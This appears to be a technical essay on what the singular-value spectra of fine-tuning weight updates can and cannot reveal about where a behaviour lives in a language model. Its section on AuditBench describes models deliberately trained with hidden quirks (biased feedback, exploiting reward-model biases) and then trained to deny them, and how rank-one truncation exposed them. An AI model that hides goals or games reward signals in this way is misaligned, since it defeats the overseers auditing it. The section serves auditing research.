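Developers usually publish weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the gap between neighbouring bf16 values grows with the size of the number. The gap is 0.00006 for numbers between 0.0078 and 0.0156, and 0.0078 for numbers just above 1.

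Fine-tuning often takes steps much smaller than that. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives the example of a weight of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.000003. A typical step is about as large as the learning rate, but the weight has to move by about 0.00004 before its bf16 value changes, which takes about thirteen steps in the same direction.

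The effect of those steps depends on how the trainer stores the weights. If the only copy is in bf16, each step is lost when the weight rounds back to its old value. This happened in Altaf's first runs, where 77 to 98 per cent of the weights never changed and the measured update was mostly an artefact. The usual remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format (fp32), where small steps add up. After Altaf switched to fp32, at most one weight in 99,000 stayed the same.

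The fp32 copy doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the network still runs on bf16 weights during training. In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning progressed more slowly because these weights often stayed the same for several steps. They solved this by rounding up or down at random. Rounding can therefore affect what a model learns, as well as how accurately we can measure the update afterwards.

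Saving the finished model in bf16 adds a small rounding error to every weight. The original checkpoint has its own rounding errors, so the difference between the two files is the true update plus an error matrix that looks much like noise. For weights of about 0.02, this error is roughly 0.25 per cent of the size of the weights, if the errors in the two files are independent. An update of 8 or 10 per cent, which is common for instruction tuning, is far larger than the error, but an update of 0.3 per cent is only slightly larger.

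Altaf checks for this by simulating the rounding error for each pair of models and using its largest singular value as a floor, since rounding alone cannot produce a stronger direction in the update. In nine of the twelve pairs that could be checked, at least 91 per cent of the update's directions were above the floor. The exceptions were the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 78 per cent, and two stages of OLMo 2 1B.

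OLMo 2 1B went through three stages of training after its base model, and its developers published a checkpoint for each:

| Stage | Size of update relative to weights | Entries exactly zero | Directions above rounding floor | Threshold count | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 9.8% | 0.0% | not computed | 0.939 | 0.080 |
| Preference training | 0.4% | 39% | 13% | 0.908 | 0.012 |
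| Reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 52% | 3% | 0.922 | 0.013 |

The last two stages, preference training and reinforcement learning, have the lowest stable ranks of all thirteen pairs. Altaf does not conclude from this that they make unusually targeted changes, because their updates may be little more than a few real directions on top of rounding error. Their high threshold counts are equally doubtful, since rounding adds many tiny singular values, which the threshold count includes and stable rank largely ignores. The simulation probably overstates the problem somewhat, because it treats the errors in the two files as independent. A weight that barely moved usually rounds to the same value in both files, so the difference is zero and adds no rounding error.

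Rounding also complicates the claim that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a network. Mukherjee and colleagues compared bf16 checkpoints and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. A weight smaller than about 0.002 can therefore move to the next bf16 value and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used a test that scales with the size of the weight, and still found that reinforcement learning left more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, only 36.3 per cent of weights were unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model already produces. That fits with rounding as the mechanism, because training on such text makes small changes, which bf16 hides.

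Rounding can distort a layer profile because it does not affect every layer equally. The same change is more likely to be rounded away where the weights are larger. Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates were about equally sparse across layers, except that the scale factors in the normalisation steps between layers hardly ever changed. Those factors are often much larger than ordinary weights. A factor just below 1 has to move by about 0.002 before its bf16 value changes, so the apparent lack of learning there may be a rounding effect.

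### The profile that fine-tuning produces by default

Even after controlling for shape and rounding, a rank measure can vary across depth for reasons unrelated to any particular behaviour. Biderman and colleagues found that updates in the first and last layers of Llama-2-7B had lower energy ranks than those in the middle. In Altaf's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average stable ranks for the four successive quarters of the layers were 0.094, 0.099, 0.103 and 0.091. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia or Python code also gave the highest value in the third quarter and the lowest in the last.

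A dip at either end of the network is therefore weak evidence that something special happened there. A better comparison for layer 1 is layer 1 in another fine-tune of the same model. The differences across depth are also much smaller than those between kinds of matrix in the same model.

The size of the change also has a default depth profile, which is much steeper. The training signal starts at the output and travels backwards, so later layers tend to receive larger updates. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested how much of the usual profile comes from this alone, using 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with between 125 million and 6.9 billion parameters. It measures changes in activations, not the spectra of weight updates, but it is the most direct evidence on why fine-tuning seems concentrated in late layers.

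For each run, Billa fed the same 290 inputs to the model before and after fine-tuning and compared the activations at seven depths. At each depth, Billa rotated one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible, then measured the remaining distance between them, which reflects only changes a rotation cannot undo. A line fitted through the seven distances has a positive slope if the change grows towards the output. Under ordinary training, the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs.

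Billa then repeated some of the runs with a control that rescales the change in each layer after every training step, so that the norm of the change is exactly one thousandth of the norm of that layer's weights. The direction of each step stays the same, but late layers no longer get larger steps. If the slope came only from larger steps, it should disappear.

Under the control, the positive slope disappeared in some models and survived in others. In BERT, OPT and GPT-2, where the attention output feeds into the MLP, 10 of 12 slopes remained positive. In Pythia and CodeGen, where attention and the MLP process the same input in parallel, only 2 of 8 remained clearly positive. When Billa fine-tuned GPT-2 to predict the next word, the slope rose from 0.513 under ordinary training to 0.605 under the control. In Pythia-160m, the same task had a slope of 0.131 under ordinary training and none under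 the control.

The training task mattered too. SimCSE trains a model to give similar internal representations to two versions of the same sentence and different ones to different sentences. With this task, the slope vanished or reversed in all four models that generate text from left to right. Billa attributes this to the task sending almost no signal to the early layers, so that the control enlarges steps there that are mostly noise. If so, the result reflects the control as much as the model.

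The contrast between the two designs also did not hold up in larger models. For next-word prediction under the control, the slope in OPT fell from 0.296 at 125 million parameters to 0.099 at 1.3 billion, while in Pythia it rose from zero at 160 million to 0.265 at 1.4 billion. Two sizes per family are too few to predict the slope at larger scales. The experiments also leave out instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which produce most of the behaviours people want to locate.

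A slope that survives the control doesn't necessarily show that late layers learned more, because small changes of equal size can accumulate in the residual stream on the way to the output. The control also changed the models more overall. When Billa trained BERT-base to fill in masked words, the control raised the distance from 0.066 to 0.292 at the shallowest depth and from 0.330 to 0.512 at the last layer. The results do support the narrower conclusion that unequal step sizes account for the whole profile in some models, and that a control is needed to identify them.

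Architecture also strongly affects how concentrated the change is. Billa averaged a second measure of activation change over tasks and found that the last of the seven depths accounted for 98 per cent of the total in GPT-2 and 41 per cent in BERT-base. An analyst who saw only the GPT-2 profile might conclude that any new behaviour was in the final layer.

### How LoRA shapes the spectrum

LoRA caps the rank of its updates, so the right noise baseline is a random product BA with the same cap rather than a full random matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a cap of 16, a random product has a stable rank between about 12.5 and 16, whereas a full random matrix has a stable rank of 1,024. Kshirsagar's chess update is still highly concentrated by this standard, because its participation ratio is 2.5 and a random update with the same cap as the chess update would have a ratio close to 32.

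Part of this concentration arises because LoRA builds each update by multiplying two matrices, B and A, which tends to exaggerate the differences between their singular values. If B and A each have singular values of 3 and 1 and their directions line up, the product has singular values of 9 and 1, and the stronger direction's share of the energy rises from 90 per cent to 99 per cent. This would help explain why the stable rank of Awofeso and colleagues' LoRA updates stayed low as they raised the cap.

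The scaling factor α can also have a large effect on effective rank. The update is (α/r)BA, where r is the rank cap and α is a number the trainer chooses. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa-base to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with caps of up to 768. At a cap of 768, the updates had effective ranks above 100 when α was twice the cap, but below 50 when α was fixed at 8. Full fine-tuning gave more than 400, compared with about 618 for a 768 × 768 matrix of noise. At the ranks for which they report accuracy, the two settings of α performed about equally well on the task, so the difference in effective rank did not reflect any clear difference in what the model had learned.

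Shuttleworth and colleagues also compared the singular directions of the whole weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, the ten strongest directions nearly always matched directions in the original matrix. After LoRA, some of the ten were not close to any original direction. Shuttleworth and colleagues call a direction an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every original direction is below a chosen threshold. Intruder dimensions appeared in LLaMA2-7B with rank caps as high as 256, and in RoBERTa mostly with rank caps of 16 or less.

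The strong new directions that LoRA adds, called intruder dimensions, may not be where it stores the new behaviour. Their number varies with the training settings. Among models that reached similar accuracy, it grew with the learning rate. It also grew with the amount of training data when LoRA's rank was capped at 8. It fell sharply when Shuttleworth and colleagues froze LoRA's matrix A with equal singular values and trained only matrix B, which suggests that multiplying the two matrices is partly responsible. Across one set of RoBERTa runs, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with how much the model forgot of its original training and no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task. Shrinking these directions after training also reduced forgetting much more than it reduced that accuracy.

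If LoRA has created a dominant new direction in a layer, it may therefore have disturbed old abilities there. The spectral profiles of a LoRA update and a full fine-tuning update could differ considerably even if the two models behave alike on the task.

### Training length and the optimiser

Longer training tends to spread a full fine-tuning update over more directions. Biderman and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B at eight points between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens of code, and the energy rank rose as training went on. At the first point, it was already 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA caps. In a much smaller experiment, Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Python code for about 680 steps and, in a separate run with more code, for about 1,820. The stable rank was 0.094 after the shorter run and 0.114 after the longer one. Repeating the shorter run with a different seed and data sample changed the value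 by less than 0.001, so the difference between the two runs is unlikely to be due to chance.

In LoRA, more training can strengthen a few directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues followed one weight matrix through training and found that the singular value of its intruder dimension kept growing. Two updates should therefore have the same fine-tuning method and similar training lengths before anyone attributes a difference in their rank to what the models learned.

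The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, determines the spectrum of every step. Suppose the average of a matrix's recent gradients has the same spectrum as the invented update from the previous section, with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. Plain gradient descent takes a step with the same proportions, so the step has a stable rank of 1.99. Muon, a newer optimiser, keeps the singular directions but makes all the singular values equal, as *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) explains. Its step therefore has a stable rank of 100.

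Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales each entry of the matrix separately, without using the singular values. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) places it between the other two. Adam reduces the weight of the strongest directions, but they still dominate the step. Its first step keeps little more than the sign of each gradient entry, and if the gradient has rank one, the matrix of those signs does too. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) describes the result as a matrix built up over many low-rank steps, whereas Muon produces a full-rank matrix in a single step.

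Flat steps can still add up to an uneven update. For example, a hundred Muon steps on a 100 × 100 matrix might all use the same singular directions, each with a strength of 1. If one direction has the same sign at every step, its total reaches 100. If the other ninety-nine change sign at random, their totals typically end up at about 10. These singular values again give the overall update a stable rank of about 2. The final spectrum therefore depends on how consistently the training data moves the weights in the same direction, as well as on how the optimiser scales each step.

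It is still unclear how far these two effects offset each other in real fine-tuning. All of Altaf's own runs used a version of Adam, and Altaf suggests using updates from other optimisers as a further baseline.

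## Can singular values alone show where a behaviour is?

Even after an analyst has accounted for noise, rounding and the choice of optimiser, a clear peak in the layer profile may not show where the behaviour is. An update's singular values limit how large its effect on the model's behaviour can be, but they don't determine the effect's actual size or sign.

### From weights to behaviour

The first step is to put a number on the behaviour. For the model that rhymes about harbours, this score could be the average log-probability of a rhyming reply over a set of prompts that mention a harbour. The gradient G of the score is a matrix of the same shape as the weight matrix, and each entry gives the rate at which the score rises as the corresponding weight increases. If the update is small, then

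change in score ≈ ⟨ΔW, G⟩ = Σ ΔWᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ.

This is the inner product of the two matrices, found by multiplying each entry of ΔW by the matching entry of G and adding up the results. Sun and colleagues use the same approximation to screen attention heads and neurons that are too numerous to test one by one.

Writing ΔW as a sum of its singular pieces, with strengths σᵢ, input directions vᵢ and output directions uᵢ, gives

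change in score ≈ Σ σᵢ (uᵢᵀ G vᵢ).

The bracket is how much the behaviour changes, per unit of strength, when the layer turns input vᵢ into output uᵢ. It is large if the layer often receives activations along vᵢ and pushing its output along uᵢ makes the network show more of the behaviour. It is negative if the push suppresses the behaviour, and zero if the piece has no effect on it. Spectral statistics depend only on the σᵢ, so they don't measure this effect.

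### The range that the singular values allow

Von Neumann's trace inequality, which *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) proves for rectangular matrices, limits the inner product of two matrices with known singular values. If γ₁, γ₂ and so on are the singular values of G, from largest to smallest, then

−Σ σᵢγᵢ ≤ ⟨ΔW, G⟩ ≤ Σ σᵢγᵢ.

The effect reaches the upper limit when ΔW and G have the same singular directions in the same order. Reversing the sign of that update gives the lower limit, and other singular directions give every value in between.

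If G = diag(1, 0), the 2 × 2 matrix with 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, the score responds only to the top left weight. The update diag(1, 0.1) raises the score by 1, diag(0.1, 1) raises it by 0.1, −diag(1, 0.1) lowers it by 1, and an update with rows (0, 1) and (0.1, 0) leaves it unchanged. All four updates have singular values of 1 and 0.1, so they have the same energy (1.01), stable rank (1.01) and effective rank (1.36). If they were the updates of four layers, every layer profile would be flat, although one layer produces the behaviour and another suppresses it.

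In large matrices, direction can matter even more. Suppose ΔW and G are both 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of rank one. If their directions match, the effect is the product of their Frobenius norms. If the directions of ΔW are random, the effect is typically about 1/4,096 as large. An update whose directions match those of G would therefore typically have more effect than a random one a thousand times larger.

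The upper limit partly supports reading a low stable rank as a sign of a targeted change. If the score depends on a single direction in the layer, so that G has rank one, the largest possible effect is σ₁‖G‖, which equals ‖ΔW‖‖G‖ divided by the square root of the update's stable rank. For two updates of equal norm with stable ranks of 4 and 100, the largest possible effect of the first is therefore five times that of the second. But the singular values cannot show whether the first update's strongest direction is related to the behaviour.

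Training does not choose directions at random. A single step of plain gradient descent is ΔW = −ηL, where η is the learning rate and L is the gradient of the training loss. To first order, this step lowers the loss by η‖L‖², which equals ‖ΔW‖²/η. If all layers have the same learning rate, each layer's share of the energy therefore equals its share of the immediate fall in the loss. This link between the weights and what the model learned supports a profile of energy, but not of rank, and it does not hold over many steps or with an optimiser such as Adam. Most importantly, it concerns the training loss as a whole. In the harbour model, most of the fall in the loss comes from learning to write numbered lists, so even exact shares for each layer would mostly show where the model learned the lists rather than the rhymes.

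### Inputs, later layers and interactions

An update can be strong in a direction that the layer's inputs hardly ever use. If a singular value is 10 and the typical activation has a component of 0.01 along its input direction, the output changes by 0.1. If the singular value is 1 and the component is 1, the output changes by 1. Two updates with the same spectrum can therefore change the output by different amounts, and only running the model on data shows which directions its activations use. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) argue that metrics computed from weights alone fail to predict how much a layer matters because they miss how the weights interact with the data passing through them.

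Later layers may then amplify a small change into a different reply, or cancel a large one. For example, most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention block and each MLP. If an update only lengthens the residual stream vector without changing its direction, this rescaling removes the change before it reaches the next block.

The gradient G accounts for inputs and later layers as long as the update is small. It doesn't account for interactions between updates, because it measures the effect of slightly changing each weight while the others stay fixed. Suppose a score equals xy, where x is a weight in layer 4, y is a weight in layer 12, and both start at zero. The gradient is zero for both weights, and changing either one alone does nothing, but changing both to 1 raises the score to 1. The behaviour then depends on the pair, and it makes little sense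 to ask how much of it is in each layer.

Two updates can also overlap, so that either is enough to produce a behaviour. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognise patterns in financial charts. Accuracy rose from 13.6 to 98.5 per cent. Keeping only the updates to the value and output matrices recovered 81 per cent of the gain, yet undoing those updates did not reduce accuracy. Keeping only the MLP updates recovered 99 per cent of the gain, and undoing them reduced accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. No single number per component could represent both how much of the gain it can produce alone and how much accuracy the model loses without it.

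### The same behaviour with different spectra

In the cases so far, the behaviour changed while the spectrum stayed the same. The spectrum can also change without affecting the behaviour, because different weights can compute exactly the same function.

An attention head applies its value matrix V and then its output matrix O, and only the product OV affects the result. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) explains that replacing V with MV and O with OM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves this product unchanged.

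Applying the same M to a model before and after fine-tuning leaves the behaviour of both versions unchanged, but it changes the update to the value matrix from ΔV to MΔV and the update to the output matrix from ΔO to ΔO·M⁻¹. For example, if ΔV = diag(1, 0.1) and ΔO = diag(1, 1), their stable ranks are 1.01 and 2. With M = diag(1, 10), the updates become diag(1, 1) and diag(1, 0.1), so their stable ranks swap. An analyst who had read the value update as concentrated and the output update as diffuse would now conclude the opposite.

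M can change a rank measure only if it stretches some directions more than others. Doubling V and halving O changes the size of the two updates but no rank measure, which is why Mason-Williams and colleagues exempt stable rank from their rescaling argument. M can also differ between the two models. If the models start out identical and only the second is rewritten, the value matrix has an update of (M − I)V, where I is the identity matrix, even though the behaviour has not changed.

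Rewriting both models in the same way can change the spectrum of the update, but it doesn't change the inner product ⟨ΔW, G⟩, which is the update's first-order effect on the behaviour. The gradient for the value matrix changes from G to (M⁻¹)ᵀG, which exactly offsets the change in the update.

Analysts can avoid the ambiguity in the value and output matrices by measuring the change in their product, O′V′ − OV, where O′ and V′ are the matrices after fine-tuning. Liao and colleagues do this for each of 96 attention heads and compute the singular value decomposition of the result. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) likewise treats this product, and the corresponding product of the query and key matrices, as the standard description of a head. The change in the product also depends on the original weights, since it equals ΔO·V + O·ΔV + ΔO·ΔV. Its singular values still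 don't measure behaviour, because they don't account for the inputs or the later layers.

MLPs have no such product, because a nonlinear gate acts between the up and down matrices. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that one can still multiply a neuron's weights in the up matrix by any positive number and divide its weights in the down matrix by the same number without changing the output. Rescaling different neurons by different amounts changes the spectra of both updates. LoRA is also ambiguous, since many pairs of thin matrices B and A have the same product, but this doesn't matter if the analyst measures BA rather than B or A alone.

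### Does it help that a model comes in one particular form?

One objection is that nobody inserts an arbitrary M in practice. Fine-tuning starts from the weights a developer releases, so the update is the difference between a matrix and its own fine-tuned version. Kim's measurements partly support this objection. In eight public models, scaling factors of only 0.84 to 1.08 would give the paired attention matrices equal norms, so ordinary training does not leave them far out of balance. But these measurements concern the overall scale of each pair, which does not affect rank measures, and not the uneven stretching that does.

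The form of the weights also affects training. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, proves that standard optimisers, including AdamW, update equivalent models differently. If we double one weight matrix and halve its partner, AdamW still takes steps of about the same absolute size, which are now too small for the first matrix and too large for the second. When Kim rescaled a 124-million-parameter model like this partway through training, its predictions barely changed at first. By the end of training, its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 3.78 higher than that of the unscaled model. A real update therefore depends on the form of the weights when fine-tuning began, as well as on the training data.

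The reply works best for comparing the same matrix across several fine-tunes of one base model, because they all start from the same form. It is much weaker for comparing the value matrices of layers 4 and 21, whose internal coordinates have no particular relation to each other. It fails if someone has rewritten one of the models being compared, which some compression tools do on purpose. Kim mentions methods that even out the range of weights between adjacent layers before rounding the weights, and others that rotate a model's internal vectors before deleting some of their components.

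### Keeping the singular values and changing the directions

Even if the released form is the right one, its singular values don't determine its singular directions. Altaf tested how much this matters using the official base and instruct versions of Qwen3-0.6B. For each attention and MLP matrix, Altaf kept the singular values of the real update, replaced its singular directions with random ones, and added the result to the base model. Altaf then measured accuracy on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a school-level mathematics benchmark.

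| Model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% |
| Base model plus random noise of the same size as the real update | 4.1% and 4.8% (two draws) |
| Base model plus the real singular values in random directions | 5.8% |
| Instruct model | 64.5% |

The weight updates of the model that scored 5.8 per cent and the model that scored 64.5 per cent have the same singular values in every attention and MLP matrix. Any layer profile of stable rank, effective rank or energy would therefore be identical for the two models, although the first can barely solve a problem and the second is a working assistant. Keeping the real singular values was hardly better than using plain noise.

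The comparison is not perfectly even, because Altaf gave the base model and its altered versions eight worked examples in plain text, while the instruct model got its usual chat format. When Altaf added the real update to the base model and used the plain-text prompt, accuracy was only 19.9 per cent. That model still had the base model's token vectors, and 59 per cent of its answers hit the length limit. Of the answers it finished, 42 per cent were right, compared with 7 to 8 per cent for the randomly altered models, so the directions still made a large difference.

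The test covers one model and one task, and it changes all layers at once. It shows that the singular values do not determine what an update does, but a profile could still happen to correlate with the location of a behaviour in real fine-tunes. The update was also large, at 12.7 per cent of the size of the weights. A random update should have little effect on any given score according to the first-order formula, but accuracy collapsed, which suggests that the terms the formula leaves out dominate at this size.

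Mason-Williams and colleagues took 100 small networks that recognised handwritten digits with an average accuracy of 96.8 per cent and replaced the trained weights of one layer at a time. The replacements were either the layer's own starting values or a fresh random draw from the same distribution, so both had the same typical spectrum. In the fourth of six layers, restoring the starting values lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while a fresh draw lowered it by 87.4. Presumably the other layers had adapted during training to the directions that the fourth layer started with. Stable rank was one of the metrics that did not distinguish the two cases.

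These networks learned from scratch, and the metrics describe whole weight matrices, not updates. Two studies of language models also look at whole matrices, before and after fine-tuning. In *ISO*, Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose reasoning had improved through reinforcement learning, and restored each matrix's old singular values while keeping its new directions. The model kept most of its gains. Putting the new singular values in the old directions did not produce comparable gains. Neither result is very surprising, because the difference in singular values was only about 3 per cent of the total change in the weights.

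He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared a base model with two supervised fine-tunes of it. Fine-tuning had scaled the main singular values within each matrix by nearly the same factor, and He and Cao attribute what the models learned to rotations of the singular directions. If they are right, a rank measure of the whole matrix, which ignores scale, would miss almost everything that fine-tuning did.

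### What follows from the weights alone

Some conclusions need no data. If a layer's weights are identical in two models, its update is zero and carries none of the difference between them. This holds even though rounding may have erased something the layer learned during training, because the released model runs on the rounded weights.

A layer with no update may still contribute to the new behaviour. Liao and colleagues trained only the last six blocks of CLIP's image network, so the earlier blocks had updates of exactly zero, but chart recognition still relied on the features those blocks computed.

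For a layer that did change, the largest singular value limits the immediate effect. If the layer receives an activation a, then

‖ΔW·a‖ ≤ σ₁‖a‖,

where ‖a‖ is the length of the activation. Rank measures cannot supply this bound, because they ignore scale. For matrices that read directly from the normalised residual stream, such as the query and gate matrices, the weights also limit the length of a. In a model of width 896 with the usual root-mean-square normalisation, the length is at most √896, or 29.9, times the largest of the learned scale factors. If that factor is 2 and σ₁ is 0.1, the update can change the matrix's output by a vector of length 6 at most.

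The bound applies only to a fixed input to the layer, so changes in earlier layers can move the output much further. It also does not limit the change in behaviour, because later layers can amplify a small difference. The bound is most useful for ruling layers out. A layer whose σ₁ is close to zero can contribute only if later layers are extremely sensitive to its change, but a large σ₁ does not show that the layer matters.

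The number of nonzero singular values also sets a firm limit on how many input dimensions an update can affect. If LoRA caps an update at rank 16 and the layer's input has 4,096 dimensions, the update has no effect on inputs in a subspace of at least 4,080 dimensions. Keeping only the k strongest directions of an update changes the layer's output for an input a by at most σₖ₊₁‖a‖, where σₖ₊₁ is the largest singular value left out. For an update with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, keeping only the strongest direction discards about half of the energy but changes the output by at most the length of the input.

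## Do the strongest singular directions carry the behaviour?

Stable rank depends on how much of an update's energy lies in its strongest direction. This would be a useful clue to behaviour if the strongest directions held what the model had learned and the weaker ones held by-products of training. Researchers test this by truncation: they compute the singular value decomposition of each weight update, keep only the k strongest directions, add the result to the original weights and run the model without further training. If the behaviour survives, those k directions are sufficient for it. Removing only the k strongest directions tests whether they are necessary.

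### Why energy is a poor guide to effect

To first order, an update changes a behaviour's score by the sum of σᵢ(uᵢᵀGvᵢ) over its singular directions, where G is the gradient of the score. For example, an update might have one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. If uᵢᵀGvᵢ equals 1 for every direction, the strongest direction contributes 10 and the others contribute 99 in total, even though the strongest holds about half of the energy. Truncating the update to rank one would then remove about nine tenths of its effect. If uᵢᵀGvᵢ is instead zero for all the weak directions, the same truncation would remove none of the effect.

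The largest singular values build up in directions where the training data consistently pushes the weights, which gives some reason to expect behaviours near the top of the spectrum. But this favours behaviours that are common in the data. In a layer of the harbour model that learned both the numbered lists and the much rarer rhymes, the rhyming could easily be among the weaker directions.

### Rank-one updates in models with hidden quirks

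AuditBench is a set of 56 language models for testing auditing methods. Each model has one of 14 hidden quirks, such as giving only positive feedback to employees of the AI company Anthropic. The developers used LoRA to train each quirk into a model, using either synthetic documents that describe the quirk or chat transcripts that demonstrate it. They then trained the model not to admit to the quirk.

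Researchers noticed that many of the updates had a single dominant direction. In one model trained on documents, most updates had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the strongest direction held at least half of the update's energy. They guessed that this direction carried the quirk and that weaker ones carried the training to conceal it. If so, cutting every update to rank one should produce a model that has the quirk and talks about it freely.

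Each truncated model answered 15 general questions that invited it to describe any unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible quirks, and the audit succeeded if another language model judged that one of the ten was correct. Over nine repetitions, the success rate was 85 to 98 per cent for models trained on documents and 18 to 38 per cent for models trained on transcripts. The baseline was AuditBench's existing tools, which also allow ten guesses but don't use the original model's weights. Truncation had the highest average success rate, but it was no better than the baseline for the transcript models. Ordinary prompting finds the quirk in about 40 per cent of the transcript models.

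This test measures whether a model describes its quirk, which is different from whether it has one. Before concealment training, the document models confessed 59 per cent of the time and the transcript models only 10.5 per cent. Even a perfect method of removing the concealment might therefore fail on the transcript models. Their updates were also less concentrated, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of concentration from that of the low initial confession rate.

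The success on document models is promising, but it doesn't show that the quirk and its concealment occupy different directions. Truncating an update with a stable rank of 2 also reduces its norm by 29 per cent. If concealment is more fragile than the quirk, shrinking the whole update by 29 per cent could expose the quirk too. The researchers did not report testing this, or testing the weaker directions alone.

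Another model was trained to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Its updates had much higher stable ranks. The investigator identified none of the biases at rank one, but it identified three at ranks two and three. At rank three, it also suspected that reward models were involved. A model with many new habits may therefore need more directions, though the evidence is weak because it comes from only one model.

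### Removing shortcuts by removing the tail

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, started instead with the weaker singular directions, where they suspected they would find a behaviour they wanted to remove. That behaviour was reliance on shortcuts, cues that usually accompany the right answer in the training data but don't justify it. In CivilComments, for example, toxic comments often mention an identity group, so a model may learn to treat the mention itself as toxic. In the other three datasets, which cover inference, paraphrase and fact-checking, the shortcut is word overlap between two texts.

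They fully fine-tuned three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on each dataset. They measured reliance on the shortcut as the difference in accuracy between examples where it works and examples where it fails. Then they truncated every weight update, keeping between 5 and 90 per cent of its singular directions.

In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, some level of truncation narrowed this gap while lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points. The best reductions ranged from 23 to 68 per cent and came from keeping 5 to 20 per cent of the directions. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Sun and Troitskii picked the best level for each combination after seeing the results. Someone using the method would need examples labelled by group to make the same choice.

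On CivilComments, keeping the same number of the weakest directions instead of the strongest made accuracy collapse faster than the gap narrowed. Keeping random directions gave results in between. So the benefit depends on which directions are kept, not just how many. LoRA did not give the same benefit either. At ranks from 16 to 256, its results stayed close to those of the full fine-tune.

No rank measure of these updates would have predicted how well truncation worked. Within each model, the singular value spectra looked nearly the same for every dataset, and capturing 90 per cent of the energy took 73 to 78 per cent of the directions in the MLP layers that Sun and Troitskii examined. The strongest directions could preserve accuracy without accounting for most of the energy.

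The controls do not rule out the possibility that truncation helped by making the update smaller. Because the spectra are so flat, keeping a fifth of the directions must discard roughly 30 per cent of the energy or more, so every successful truncation also shrank the update considerably. Random selection keeps the same number of directions but even less energy. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that the improvement may come from removing the shortcut selectively, from moving the model back towards its original state, or from both.

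Another experiment by Sun and Troitskii makes the simplest version of their explanation harder to accept. They added a fixed marker to every negative film review in the training data, and the model learned to rely on the marker instead of the review. A cue this consistent ought to produce strong directions, yet keeping only the top 5 per cent of directions reduced the gap from about 0.83 to 0.04 and raised accuracy from 51 to 87 per cent, almost the original model's level. Sun and Troitskii argue that when the model has only a shortcut to learn, the update has no division between task and shortcut, so truncation can only shrink it. They may be right, but then even a single, simple and dominant behaviour can depend on more than the strongest directions.

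### Why the size of the update must match

Shrinking every direction of an update by the same factor can remove one behaviour and leave another intact. Suppose a classifier labels a comment harmless when its score is positive, and the original model gives a harmless comment a score of 2. Fine-tuning adds 4 because of the comment's content and subtracts 7 because of a shortcut, the mention of an identity group, so the total is −1 and the label is wrong. Halving the whole update gives 2 + 2 − 3.5 = 0.5, which is correct. For a harmless comment where the shortcut adds 7 instead, the score falls from 13 to 7.5 and the label stays correct. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of comment closes, although the edit halved the effects of content and shortcut alike.

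A truncated model should be compared with one whose whole update is scaled down to the same norm. Only if the truncated model does better is there evidence for the choice of directions. Scaling can also be useful in itself. Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied models between the original and instruction-tuned versions in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, because instruction tuning can cause forgetting or make a model too talkative.

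### A cutoff based on noise

*Spectral Unforgetting* provides one of the few size-matched tests. Its method removes directions whose singular values fall below a noise cutoff, on the assumption that this noise is what damages other abilities. For an n × n matrix, the cutoff is 2.31s√n, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. This is slightly above the noise edge of 2s√n, because a direction just above the edge contains so much noise that keeping it makes the estimate of the signal worse. The method estimates s from the median singular value, so the cutoff is about 2.86 times the median. In one MLP matrix of Llama-3.2-3B, 30 of 3,072 directions exceeded the cutoff.

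This cutoff minimises the expected squared error in reconstructing the signal matrix. That error does not measure behaviour, so finding out whether the discarded part is harmful requires a separate test. Harm is plausible, given how badly random noise damaged the model in Altaf's experiment.

The main experiment covered 14 fine-tunes, seven each of Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, and nine benchmarks unrelated to the training task. Some scores fell severely. For example, training Qwen on medical questions lowered its GSM8K score from 93.0 to 1.1 per cent. On average, the cutoff recovered 81 per cent of the losses, kept 73 per cent of the incidental gains on other benchmarks and retained 97 per cent of accuracy on the training task. Halving the whole update gave similar results for losses (76 per cent) and the training task (98 per cent), but kept only 56 per cent of the incidental gains.

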